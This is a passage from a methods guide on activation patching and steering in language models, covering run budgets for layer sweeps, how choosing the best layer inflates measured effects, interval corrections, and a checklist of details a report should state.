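| Coarse sweep | 100 search pairs | 8 layers × 2 positions × 100 pairs × 2 directions × 2 donors | 6,400 |
| Fine sweep | 100 search pairs | 3 layers × 2 positions × 100 pairs × 2 directions × 2 donors | 2,400 |
| Final test | 100 held-out pairs | 2 layers × 2 positions × 100 pairs × 2 directions × 2 donors | 1,600 |
| Total | | | 10,400 |

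Patching every layer would take 25,600 runs for the search alone. The coarse sweep avoids most of these runs, but it could miss an effect that rises and falls between two tested layers. *How Far Can You Steer?* reduces this risk by scanning all layers at two strengths, then testing the nine layers around the best one at nine strengths.

To choose a layer for steering, the researcher can first estimate a direction at each layer from 50 of the search pairs. The candidates are the three layers with the highest d′ among those where patching works, plus the middle layer as a baseline. Patching whole vectors isn't enough to choose the layer, because recovery at the last token is always complete after the last layer. Testing the four candidates at five strengths on one prompt from each of the other 50 search pairs takes 1,000 steered runs, plus 1,000 for each random direction. The researcher then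 tests the chosen layer and strength once on the held-out pairs.

### How picking the best layer inflates the result

Suppose that steering works equally well at all 32 layers, changing the answer to 60% of prompts. With 100 prompts, each measured rate has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 0.049. If the errors at different layers are independent, the highest of the 32 rates will be about 2.07 standard errors too high on average. The "best" layer will then appear to change about 70% of answers, or 79% if only 30 prompts are used.

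In practice, the errors are correlated because all the layers use the same prompts. If the errors of any two layers have a correlation of ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 halves it, from ten points to five. Testing the chosen layer on the held-out pairs would give 60% on average.

*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) measured how much choosing a layer on the test data inflates scores for models of brain recordings. Choosing the layer on validation data instead lowered the peak score by 0.034 on average, and by as much as 0.191. In 9 of 36 comparisons, an intermediate layer appeared to beat the model's output only because the researchers had picked it on the test data.

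A researcher without enough data for a separate test can widen the intervals instead. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) suggests dividing the permitted error rate by the number of candidates. For 32 layers, this lowers the rate from 5% to 0.16% and widens each interval from 1.96 to about 3.16 standard errors on either side. In the example, that is 15 points instead of 10.

Held-out data give a fair estimate of the chosen layer's performance, but don't prove that it is the best layer. If neighbouring layers do about as well, reporting a range of layers is more accurate. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) steers at three layers partly because a single best layer can be "one lucky spike".

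### What others need to check the result

A report on such measurements should state:

- the exact model, its number of layers, whether the count starts at 0 or 1, and whether the vectors come from a layer's input or output
- the token positions for the probe and for the intervention
- how the researchers defined the state, built the prompt pairs and divided them between training, choosing a layer and the final test
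- the type of probe, its settings, and the scores of its controls at every layer
- the formula for the intervention, the data behind its direction, the number of layers it changes at once, and the size of the step relative to the stream or to the gap between the classes
- the output score before and after the intervention, with the same figures for an unrelated donor or random directions
- the whole curve across layers with its uncertainty, including layers and models where nothing happened
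- every layer, position and strength that the researchers tried, and which data they used to choose among them
- any criterion they set in advance and missed, and any result they reran because it had looked promising
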